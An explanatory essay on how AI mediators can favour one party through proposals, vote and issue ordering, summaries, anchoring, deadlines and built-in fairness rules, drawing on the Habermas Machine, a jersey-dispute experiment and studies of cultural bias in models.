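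Training can address some shared biases. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had a tempting but irrelevant feature, and report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability. To use this method, developers must know which features to include. Deployers can also delete source labels from the model's input, but in a dispute the source is often relevant. An archived copy of the website is better evidence of its contents than the seller's memory, and without the labels a mediator can't give the archived copy more weight.

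## Steering through summaries, agendas and settlement proposals

A mediator can favour one side without naming a winner. Suppose a seller will accept $400 or more for a used piano, because a dealer has offered her $400. A buyer will pay up to $800, because he can get a similar piano elsewhere for that price. These are their walk-away values, what each can get without an agreement. If the mediator makes a final proposal of either $500 or $700, both do better by accepting it. They agree freely in either case, but choosing $700 over $500 moves $200 from the buyer to the seller. Their consent doesn't reveal this shift, because neither sees the proposal the mediator could have made instead.

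How far a mediator can steer the price depends on the gap between the two parties' walk-away values. If the seller wouldn't go below $590 or the buyer above $610, the mediator could shift the price by at most $20. Parties can also push back, for instance by rejecting a proposal of $700 and offering $550. But after private talks with each side, the mediator may be the only one with both figures.

### The order of votes and issues

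When three or more people are in dispute, the order of votes can decide the result. Suppose three siblings have inherited a house. Ana would most like to sell it, then to rent it out, then to keep it for family holidays. Ben prefers renting, then keeping, then selling. Cara prefers keeping, then selling, then renting. Two of the three prefer selling to renting, two prefer renting to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. A mediator who suggests voting on two options, then putting the winner against the third, can get any result:

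| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell or rent | Sell | Sell or keep | Keep |
| Rent or keep | Rent | Rent or sell | Sell |
| Keep or sell | Keep | Keep or rent | Rent |

The option that the mediator holds back for the second vote always wins. If the siblings anticipate this and vote tactically in the first round, a different option wins in each row, but the order of the votes still determines the winner.

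The order in which two disputants take up the issues can matter as much as it does in a vote, even though neither can outvote the other. In Hale and Gratch's experiment on the jersey dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance. The model that played the buyer had a fixed division of points, based on those of earlier human buyers.

| Issue | Buyer's points | Sellers' average points |
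|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 38.9 for no refund |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 if it stays up | 30.3 if it comes down |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 if it comes down | 15.7 if it stays up |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15.1 |

Suppose the mediator starts with the reviews. If both sides remove their reviews, the buyer gains 2 points and an average seller gains 14.6, so they agree. When they turn to the refund, the seller would lose about 19.5 points by giving a partial one, and the buyer can now offer only an apology worth 15.1, so the seller refuses. If the mediator had discussed everything together, the buyer could have offered to remove the bad review in exchange for a partial refund, and both would have been better off. Starting with the reviews hurts the buyer, who gives up what they needed to trade for the refund, though it looks helpful because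 both sides gain on that issue. A rule that no term binds anyone until the parties have settled every issue would prevent this.

### What summaries leave out

Parties often learn about each other's case from the mediator's summary. Most recent experiments on what models leave out use political opinions rather than disputes, but they show how omissions arise.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. To check how well a summary represented each speaker, they had another model reconstruct that person's contribution from the summary alone, then compared it with the original speech. Two Claude models represented the early speakers best. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published regression implies a similarity score of about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.17 for someone in the middle of the debate,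 where 1 is a perfect match. Two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less bias.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this bias. It worked better to have them summarise each speech separately under fixed headings (such as position, argument and proposal), then combine the summaries theme by theme. Sonnet 4's scores became roughly 0.38 and 0.26, so some of the gain for speakers in the middle came from a loss for the first. Speakers from left-of-centre parties also did better than others, mainly because the summaries left out less of what they said.

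Even in a dispute between two people, a summary of a long exchange may leave out evidence from the middle, such as the seller's best evidence in message 15 of 30. Order may matter less when the submissions are short. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no meaningful effect of order when 18 models summarised brief written opinions from Americans.

The researchers did find a bias against minority views. They asked 1,000 people for an opinion on tariffs and whether they thought most Americans would disagree with it. All the models represented people who expected disagreement less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about AI, the gap was about 0.02. When software instead picked out unusual opinions by their content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, and they almost disappeared when the researchers divided the opinions at random. The people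 who expected disagreement often sounded unsure, which may have made their views harder to summarise. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave something out. But in a mediation between a landlord and 40 tenants, one tenant's unusual complaint may need its own solution.

### What rewording changes

A summary can include every point and still favour one account through its emphasis. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries from 27 models and found that they often contained more of this framing than summaries written by people. The study measured how often framing occurred, but not whom it favoured.

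Adri lets parties correct their summaries, but *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this protects people less than one would hope. In the experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People changed only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

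Readers who didn't know which version was which found the writers more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7) in the AI versions. In follow-up experiments, warning people about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The distortion was smaller when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite than when it had only a numerical rating, so a long intake chat should help. Still, a seller willing to give a small partial refund might approve a summary that makes him sound immovable, and the buyer would then respond to that summary.

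One-sided text can also change readers' opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics. A one-sided AI summary moved attitudes toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes slightly further but didn't significantly change what people intended to do. Disputants have money at stake and know the events firsthand, so a summary of the facts would probably move them less. A summary of the law may move them more, since most of them know less about it.

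*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, biased writing assistants shifted both the opinions people expressed and what they believed afterwards. An intake chat that suggests answers could therefore alter a party's account before anyone summarises it.

### The first figure

Adri proposes terms before either party has made an offer, so its figure may be the first they see. If the piano's buyer and seller each accept the first proposal that beats their walk-away value, the piano will sell for $780 when the mediator starts there and works down, but for $420 when the mediator starts there and works up. Real people hold out for more, but anchoring can change how much more they expect, as it changed the damages judges awarded.

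Models anchor as well. In one simulated negotiation in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o played both a seller hoping to get $2,550 for an apartment and a buyer hoping to pay $1,530. The seller opened at $2,850, and they settled at $2,400. The paper also compares 50 cases in which the seller made the same opening offer to GPT-4o and to o1, a model that reasons before answering. In 35 of them, o1 got the lower price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer.

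Some models also drift toward a particular figure without any anchor from the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended toward $225,000, the least the seller would take, whichever side they were on. A mediator built on such a model might give nearly all the gains to buyers without being told to. But these models were bargaining for one side, and they are small and old by current standards, so we can't infer from these experiments how large the effect would be in mediation.

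A figure can influence the mediator even when the parties don't see it. The mediator Myer Sankary kept ChatGPT's figure from the landlord and the guarantor, so it couldn't anchor them directly. But he knew the figure when talks resumed, and the parties settled only $5,000 below it. The result doesn't show whether knowing the figure affected how he handled the talks.

### Deadlines

A deadline can turn a suggestion into something close to an ultimatum. If the piano seller has to empty her flat by Friday, she can reject $450 on Monday and wait for a better proposal, but rejecting it on Friday afternoon means taking the dealer's $400. Whoever writes the last proposal before the deadline can therefore choose almost any figure between the two walk-away values. Adri's process has a time limit too, so its last proposal may carry more weight than its first.

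The same timetable can also cost one party more than the other. If the buyer is paying $20 a day to hire a piano, a week's pause costs him $140 and the seller nothing, so he has a reason to accept a worse price today. Yet a mediator who calls for time to reflect would seem even-handed. Deployers could limit this problem by agreeing the timetable with both parties before anyone makes an offer, though they would first have to ask what delay costs each party.

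### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI system for finding agreement uses several of these methods at once. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it on small groups who disagreed about questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group never talk to each other directly. The process works as follows:

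1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write a batch of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on human preferences, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. The group ranks these statements, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
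6. The system generates and selects revised statements using the critiques, and the group ranks those too.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares every pair of candidates, so nobody can pick the winner by choosing the order of votes. If the majorities run in a circle, the method gives priority to the stronger ones. The three siblings would get a tie, because all their majorities are two to one. Two disputants with opposite rankings would tie on every pair, so the rule would do little for the jersey dispute. The first model also still determines which candidates are on the list, so if it leaves out keeping the house, the siblings will vote to sell it.

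The study's 5,734 participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes that the groups also ended up less divided, while groups without a mediator did not.

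Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning and compared them to see whose views the statements reflected. Minority opinions had about as much weight in the initial statements as the minority's share of the group, and more in the statements revised after critiques. If one person in a group of five disagreed with the rest, for example, that person's opinion would tend to have more than 20% of the weight in the revised statement. This may be because dissenters have more to criticise. Giving them extra weight isn't necessarily partial, because a statement meant for everyone has to address the strongest objections. Tessler and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs, which is some evidence that biased statements didn't sway the group towards them.

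Critics have objected mainly to the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but says AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, which a process without direct conversation can hardly do.

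Members of the team have since replied that common ground can include a clear account of where people disagree, and that participants remain free to reject any statement. They add that designers can change the voting rule, for instance to give minorities more weight. These replies answer the objection to consensus fairly well, but not Palomo Hernández's, since an adjustable rule still reflects somebody's choice.

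The team has also proposed a way to reach larger groups. A thousand people would first seek agreement at 100 tables of ten, then in ten clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. If each stage used a simple majority, 216 well-placed people could decide the result, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine looks for wider agreement than a simple majority, but whoever assigns people to tables would still have some influence. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them the time of reading and writing statements. Participants would then also depend on their representatives to describe their views accurately.

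### More proposals in the jersey dispute

Hale and Gratch tested a live AI mediator on a dispute with definite terms. Each of the 164 human sellers had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. A small model read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote a message to the parties. It was instructed to be neutral and guide them to a voluntary agreement.

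Someone walked away in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% of those without a mediator and 58.0% of those with a human mediator. These differences weren't statistically significant, since chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). The 95% range for the gap between AI and human mediators runs from 30 percentage points fewer walkouts with AI to 8 points more, so the experiment can't establish that the AI helped people settle.

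The mediators could step in after every message. The AI suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review, at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises. In a comparable message, the AI noted that the seller wanted to give no refund, then offered two options: the buyer could return the jersey for a full refund or keep it for a partial one. In another message, the AI offered a choice between store credit and a full refund. Both times, the AI asked the seller to choose how to compensate the buyer and left out settlements without compensation. Hale and Gratch published these messages as examples of trade-offs, so they don't establish how often the AI did this, and some compensation may well have been reasonable.

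They do show why more proposals give a mediator more room to steer. A mediator who calls for compromise leaves the terms to the parties, while one who proposes a package chooses the figure, which issues to link and which alternatives to leave out. Both kinds of mediator in the experiment could also see how each party had valued the issues. Using the points in the earlier table, removing both reviews and giving a full refund is worth 73 points to the buyer and 30.3 to an average seller. Removing both reviews without a refund is worth 16 points to the buyer and 69.2 to the seller. The study scored walking away as zero, so both parties do better with either package. A mediator who wanted the highest total would push for the full refund (103.3 points against 85.2), even though it gives the seller less than half as much as the other package. Whether a higher total justifies such a split depends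 on what counts as a fair proposal.

When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce higher totals than those mediated by humans, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Taken separately, the effect was significant for sellers but not for buyers. The two estimates were similar, however, so this isn't good evidence that the AI favoured sellers. Hale and Gratch didn't test impartiality, and doing so would have been difficult because the sellers were human and the buyers were models. Any difference between the sides could come from the mediator, the roles or the players.

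Frequent proposals do make an AI mediator easier to check for bias. Selective facilitation is hard to spot in any single remark, but the terms of a proposed settlement are explicit, so a researcher can work out what each side would get and whether the same side repeatedly gets the better deal.

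## Fairness rules and values that developers build in

A mediator that proposes terms has to choose among the terms that both parties might accept. Even if it never states a rule for choosing, its proposals will fit some ideas of fairness better than others. Reasonable people disagree about these ideas, and in the jersey dispute they lead to different settlements.

### Three settlements for one jersey

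We can score every deal using the points that the buyer and the average seller gave each issue in Hale and Gratch's experiment, counting a partial refund as half of a full one.

Suppose both sides apologise, which takes no points from either, and walking away is worth zero, as in the experiment. There are twelve possible deals, because the refund has three levels and each review can stay up or come down. If the seller gives a full refund and both reviews come down, the buyer gets 57 points for the refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's review and 13 for the apology, or 86 in total. The seller gets 30.3 for the removal of the buyer's review and 15.1 for the apology, or 45.4 in total.

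A utilitarian would choose the deal with the largest total score for the two sides. Under the max-min rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the best deal is the one that is best for whoever does worse. Under the mathematician John Nash's rule, it is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over walking away. A deal's product is small if either side gains almost nothing. A strict egalitarian would choose the deal with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

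| Deal, with both sides apologising | Buyer | Seller | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 | 45.4 | Largest total (131.4) |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 70 | 61.1 | Largest product (4,277) and max-min (61.1) |
| Partial refund, both reviews kept | 55.5 | 50.25 | Most equal scores (a gap of 5.25) |

Both sides would do better with a full refund and only the buyer's review removed than with the most equal deal, even though the most equal deal looks like a natural compromise. Strict equality can even count against an apology that takes no points from the seller. If the seller gives that full refund without apologising, the scores are 57 and 61.1, and the gap shrinks to 4.1 only because the buyer has lost 13 points.

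The utilitarian choice could easily have been different. It beats the runner-up by only 0.3 points, because the buyer values removing the seller's review at 16 and the average seller values keeping it at 15.7. Individual sellers varied widely on this issue, so the answer would change for many of them. People also ranked their preferences differently when Hale and Gratch asked again after the dispute. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order.

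### Whose points, and compared with what?

Adding up points assumes that one of the buyer's points matters as much as one of the seller's. If the seller's livelihood depends on her reputation, someone might argue for counting her points double. The largest total would then come from giving no refund and removing only the buyer's review, which leaves the buyer with 13 of his 100 points. The max-min rule would shift in the buyer's favor, to a full refund with both reviews removed, because the seller would now look better off. Nash's rule would make the same choice as before, since doubling her points doubles every product. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on sharing food within a household, gives this as an advantage of Nash's rule over the other two.

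The value of walking away can matter just as much. A real seller who walks away keeps her money and leaves her review up, which is worth 54.6 points to the average seller. The buyer keeps his review up, which is worth 14 points to him. The deal with the largest total and the deal with the most equal scores both leave the seller worse off than no deal. When applied to gains over walking away, Nash's rule and the max-min rule now choose a partial refund with only the buyer's review removed, which gives the buyer 41.5 points and the seller 80.55. A buyer with a good chance of winning in court would have a better alternative to a deal, which would shift the result back towards him. A mediator that claims to follow Nash's rule therefore also has to explain what it assumes will happen if talks fail.

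Nash's rule is a common assumption in applied economics, but *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects to it when a mediator or arbitrator decides for the group. Suppose two siblings both want the family dog and value it equally. Giving the dog to either one makes the product of their gains zero, while a coin toss gives each an even chance and makes the product of their expected gains positive, so a mediator following Nash's rule would choose the toss. But under the standard theory of rational choice, nobody can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Some theorists reply that an equal chance is itself fair, and that this fairness justifies giving up rationality in the technical sense. Most people would probably accept the coin toss.

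### How models divide things

Researchers have mostly studied models' ideas of fairness by asking them to divide items among people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that people had solved in an earlier study. In one, three people share three items and $5:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
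| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets the first item, B gets the second item and the $5, and C gets the third item, everyone ends up with 45. In the study, 55.1% of people proposed this solution. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. Judging by their explanations, the models usually gave out items one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total value but rarely equal shares.

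Yet when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of solutions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude usually picked it too. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. An AI mediator might therefore apply one idea of fairness when it writes a proposal and another when it chooses between drafts.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested models from the same generation on a much larger set of random problems. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide items "fairly". The models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but often left someone envying another person's share even with the best item removed from it. In GPT-4o's divisions, the most envious person valued their own share, on average, at about 35% of that reduced share.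 An ordinary algorithm that maximised Nash's product always avoided this kind of envy and still achieved 86% of the highest total.

These models are now old. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) included the more recent GPT-5.6-Terra in *Fair Like Us?*, but they asked models to judge their own share instead of dividing things between others. Each model played one of four pirates splitting a treasure, and Han and colleagues compared its answers with those of 150 people. People said their share was acceptable 73% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra did so 30% of the time. The models were especially likely to accept envy-free divisions, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share.

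The wording of the question also affected which standard the models used. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the three models whose reasoning they examined often checked whether it was proportional or envy-free. When asked whether they wanted to swap, the models mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A deployer who asks a model "Would the seller find this acceptable?" may therefore get a different settlement from one who asks "Would the seller prefer something else?"

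Most of the models never agreed to a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, though a substantial fraction of people did. A model that behaves this way might not expect a seller to give a refund out of sympathy for the buyer's nephew. Han and colleagues also warn that a strict standard can block agreements the people involved would have accepted. But the experiment was about treasure, and envy-freeness fits the jersey dispute poorly because the buyer and seller can't swap positions.

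### Where the defaults come from

Cookson and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may share a view of fairness because the companies train them on largely the same text. This would explain why all three models favoured high totals, and why it made little difference whether siblings were dividing heirlooms or teams were dividing machines. It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test it by training a model on different text. Human ratings could also contribute, since raters usually see only one party's request.

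Some developers write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, including to generate training examples. Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself by default and not to moralise unless asked for ethical guidance. It also cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about how well Claude handles real situations. In *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the blogger learntechmaury quotes a further aim, that Claude should be "unbiased and even-handed".

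These are sensible aims for an assistant, but they don't determine whether the buyer should get $30 or $50. A model that has learned not to lecture people might also be slow to tell a seller that she is in the wrong, though this is speculation. Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, considers the document a real contribution to transparency, but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. People can check whether Claude follows the published principles, but a disputant can't use them to predict a settlement, and a deployer can add its own values in the system prompt.

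Past settlements are another possible source. A deployer might show the model a few hundred old cases as examples, or fine-tune it on them, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset. When Hosseini and Khanna told models how many people had chosen each division, the answers the models chose most often changed significantly. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on human judgments, and one of them improved mainly by copying the most common answer. If most old refund disputes ended at half the price, a model trained on them might propose half even when the buyer deserves a full refund. It could also learn any prejudice behind settlements like those in Albuquerque.

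### Compromise or rights?

Many people would guess that chatbots prefer compromise and apologies to telling someone they are right, and Hale and Gratch's experiment shows signs of this. The AI mediator offered a choice between a 20% store credit, which required a brief apology from the buyer, and a full refund, which required him to pay for return shipping. If the website did promise a Kobe Bryant jersey, a buyer who took the credit would be apologising to someone who had sold him the wrong thing.

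The AI mediator also calmed sellers down. Another model rated the emotions in their messages, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. Human mediators had no significant effect.

This is weak evidence of a built-in preference for compromise. The system prompt asked for an agreement, and the facts were in dispute, so the model had no clear right to enforce. The model also asked the parties to back up their claims more often than the human mediators did. The human mediators had a reason to favour a settlement too, since they earned a bonus only if the parties agreed. GPT-4o's advice in the earlier dispute over a picture on social media is more suggestive, because it proposed posting a different picture, whereas the human writer said that the law required deletion. But that is one case, and people from different cultures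 may disagree about which response was better.

A researcher could easily test this directly by running the jersey dispute with and without an archived copy of the website that proves the buyer right. If the model still proposed a partial refund and mutual apologies when it had the proof, it would be favouring compromise over the buyer's rights.

### Splitting the difference with a baseless claim

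Splitting the difference can favor the party with the weaker case, even though it satisfies swap invariance and appears neutral because it treats both parties' figures alike. Suppose a contractor demands $10,000 for work that nobody ordered, and the homeowner offers nothing. The midpoint is $5,000. If a court would award either the full amount or nothing, the average award is $5,000 only if the contractor has a 50% chance of winning. With a 2% chance, it is $200. A mediator who proposes the midpoint therefore treats an almost hopeless claim as if it had an even chance of success. The contractor could also have raised the midpoint to $10,000 by demanding $20,000, without any new evidence.

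A baseless claim can still be worth settling. If the contractor is certain to lose but the homeowner would spend $1,500 on a defence, settling for anything less saves the homeowner money. A mediator could split the difference between the parties' walk-away values instead of their demands, which is what Nash's rule does when only money is at stake. The contractor would then get at most $750. This still rewards him for being a nuisance, and the homeowner may prefer to fight on principle, but it is far less arbitrary than $5,000.

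More sophisticated formulas have the same weakness. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) considers how to share 100 between one person who claims 50 and another who claims 100. Equal awards give each person 50, proportional division gives them 33.3 and 66.7, and a compromise between the two gives them 37.5 and 62.5. If the smaller claimant raises the claim to 100, that person's award rises from 33.3 to 50 under proportional division but stays at 50 under equal awards. But if the original claim of 50 was invented, that person still gets at least a third of the money under all three methods. The formulas are meant for claims that somebody has already checked, so a mediator who skips that step to avoid taking sides helps whoever has the weaker case.

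### Choosing the rule openly

A developer can make the rule an explicit setting. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, gave an early demonstration. Like the later Habermas Machine, their system generated candidate statements from a small group's opinions on political questions and predicted how strongly each person would agree with each one. It then combined the predictions, written u₁ to uₙ for a group of n people, into a single score:

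W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α controls how heavily the system penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average, so the system is utilitarian. As α approaches 1, the formula ranks candidates by Nash's product, and as α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts. In the jersey dispute, raising α from 0 to about 0.05 is enough to change the outcome from removing both reviews to removing only the buyer's.

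The system worked well by other measures. On questions that had divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the utilitarian version's statement 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% when the researchers left out the scoring step. But when Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules, no rule reliably beat the others by its own standard. The only clear difference was that utilitarian statements pleased the least satisfied person more than max-min statements did, although the max-min rule is meant to please that person. They think this may be because the utilitarian version already helped dissenters. The choice of rule probably matters more for settlement terms, because the seller pays for any refund to the buyer, while a vague statement can satisfy everyone.

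A declared rule lets the parties check the result, provided the system follows it. Cookson and colleagues found that models followed a fairness criterion best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical goal and never used the word "fair". Even then, Claude put the total first. A safer design would have the language model find out what the parties want and ordinary software apply the rule. In the jersey dispute, the software would compare twelve deals.

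A party who knows the rule can also exaggerate, but this can backfire. Suppose the mediator uses Nash's rule with walking away worth zero, and the average seller claims that the refund matters 70 points to her and every other issue 10. She then avoids the refund, but the buyer's bad review stays up, and the outcome's value by her true preferences falls from 61.1 points to 54. A more careful lie, with 60 points for the refund, 18 for the buyer's review, 20 for her own review and 2 for an apology, would raise it to 80.55.

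The parties could instead choose the rule themselves. This respects their control over the outcome, but they have to choose before they know what each rule would give them. Otherwise each will argue for the rule that gives them the better settlement, the buyer for the largest total and the seller for the largest product, and they will be arguing about the settlement itself. An experienced seller may know in advance which rule usually suits sellers. A buyer with one dispute probably won't, so worked examples would help the buyer more than the names of the rules.

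For a dispute with several issues, the most promising option is to show the parties several proposals and explain the rule behind each. Of the three deals in the first table, both sides prefer a full refund with only the buyer's review removed to a partial refund with both reviews kept, so they can drop the partial refund. The two remaining deals differ only in whether the seller's review comes down. The parties can now argue about that review instead of who lied, and neither has had to accept the mediator's idea of fairness. The mediator still decides which rules to include, so it should let the parties add their own proposals. When one side has a strong legal claim, the list should also include what a court would probably order.

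## Cultural and linguistic bias in handling conflict

A mediator cannot apply any fairness rule without knowing what each party wants, and people differ in how openly they say so. In some families and workplaces, people state a grievance and ask for a remedy, while in others it is polite to hint or to let a relative raise the matter. A mediator who expects one of these habits may misread a party who follows the other.

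### Traditions of handling conflict

The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey based face-negotiation theory on "face", the respect that people claim from others. In a conflict, people can protect their own face or the other person's. According to the theory, people in individualist societies worry more about their own face and argue more directly. People in collectivist societies care more about the other person's face, so they more often avoid an argument or give way, and may stay silent out of courtesy.

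A related theory divides cultures by where people think a person's worth comes from. Hale and colleagues designed the jersey dispute with this theory in mind. In dignity cultures, typical of the West, people think everyone has worth by nature, so an insult does little damage. In honour cultures, which Hale and colleagues associate with the Middle East and South America, people have to claim their worth and defend it. In face cultures, typical of East Asia, worth depends on other people's respect, and retaliating against an insult lowers it further. If a buyer calls a seller "a liar and a crook", the seller might therefore shrug, answer furiously or go quiet, and a seller who goes quiet may be as hurt as one who answers furiously.

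Traditions also differ on who should take part. If elders or relatives normally settle disputes, an agreement two people make without consulting them may not last. Professional mediators in the United States are usually strangers to both sides, but many communities prefer a respected insider who knows the history and can hold people to their promises. An insider can be impartial but is rarely independent. An AI mediator is a stranger to everyone, which suits some traditions better than others. The aim can differ too. Adri's process leads to a written settlement, but some disputants mainly want to be on speaking terms again and may take a request for a signature as distrust.

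Critics object that such types exaggerate the differences between nations. Suppose, using invented figures, that indirectness on a seven-point scale averages 4.5 in one country and 4 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If we pick one person at random from each, the person from the "direct" country will be the more indirect 36% of the time. The same person may also be blunt with a supplier and careful with an uncle. Hale and colleagues therefore looked beyond nationality and asked each participant 18 questions about attitudes to dignity, face and honour, such as whether people "must always be ready to defend their honor".

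### An open demand and a hint

Dana and Sam share a rented bakery kitchen. Sam has broken Dana's mixer. Dana tells the AI mediator that she wants $600 for it and the kitchen to herself on Saturdays. Sam writes that it has been a hard spring for everyone, that his father always said bread was best made early, and that he is sure Dana will be reasonable. He wants the early mornings, which Dana now has, but he considers it rude to ask outright. If each of them divided 100 points among the issues, the result would look like this:

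| Issue | Dana | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the mixer | 50 if Sam pays $600 | 30 if Sam pays nothing |
| Saturdays | 30 | 10 |
| Early mornings | 20 | 60 |

The mediator lists Dana's two demands in its summary and adds that Sam hopes for a fair solution. It proposes that Sam pay $300 and Dana have Saturdays. Nobody mentions the mornings, so Dana keeps them. She gets 75 points and Sam gets 15. If the summary had included the mornings, the mediator could have proposed that Sam take them, pay the full $600 and give up Saturdays. Dana would then have got 80 points and Sam 60, so the omission leaves both of them worse off.

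This mediator would pass a test that swaps only the names, because it would have treated Dana the same way if she had hinted. A better test is to rewrite Sam's hint as a direct request and see whether the proposal changes. Letting Sam correct the summary may not help much, since someone who avoids making demands may also avoid telling a mediator it made a mistake.

A mediator's instructions can also suit one style of handling conflict better than another. The instructions in Hale and Gratch's experiment gave the AI mediator a clear reason to step in when someone sent an angry message, but it might have overlooked a party who had politely stopped trying. Its calming effect also isn't a benefit in every tradition, or even in every mediator's view. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely.

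Their experiment can't show how an AI mediator would treat Sam. The mediator didn't need to interpret hints because it could see how many points each side had given each issue, and all the human participants lived in the United States.

### Whose values models express

Researchers have more often compared models' values with those of people in different countries. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models gave answers most like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries (described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

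In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers representing different world regions, which weren't named. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, about twice the 10% expected from an even spread, and 23.9% of the time in family dilemmas. They chose the Eastern European and the Middle Eastern and North African answers less than 6% of the time each. Their explanations mentioned assertiveness only 5.2% of the time. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, and human reviewers checked that each was reasonable for its region, but the models' choices may still reflect how the OpenAI model portrayed each region's advice.

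Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, posing as users from ten countries. Other models rated the advice from 1 (group-minded) to 5 (individualist). It averaged 0.76 points more individualist than surveys in those countries would suggest, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, in Nigeria. But advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the surveys would suggest. Advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points more group-minded than the surveys would suggest, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes.

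The scoring makes the country results less reliable. When Jeripity Venkata converts the survey answers to scores, Japan gets a 5, the highest possible, on four of the ten dilemmas, so any less extreme advice counts as too group-minded. Nigeria scores at or near the minimum on the same four, so almost any advice counts as too individualist. Still, it's plausible that models' information about some countries is outdated. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on the values of 40 countries, and its title suggests that they capture differences between countries better than changes over time.

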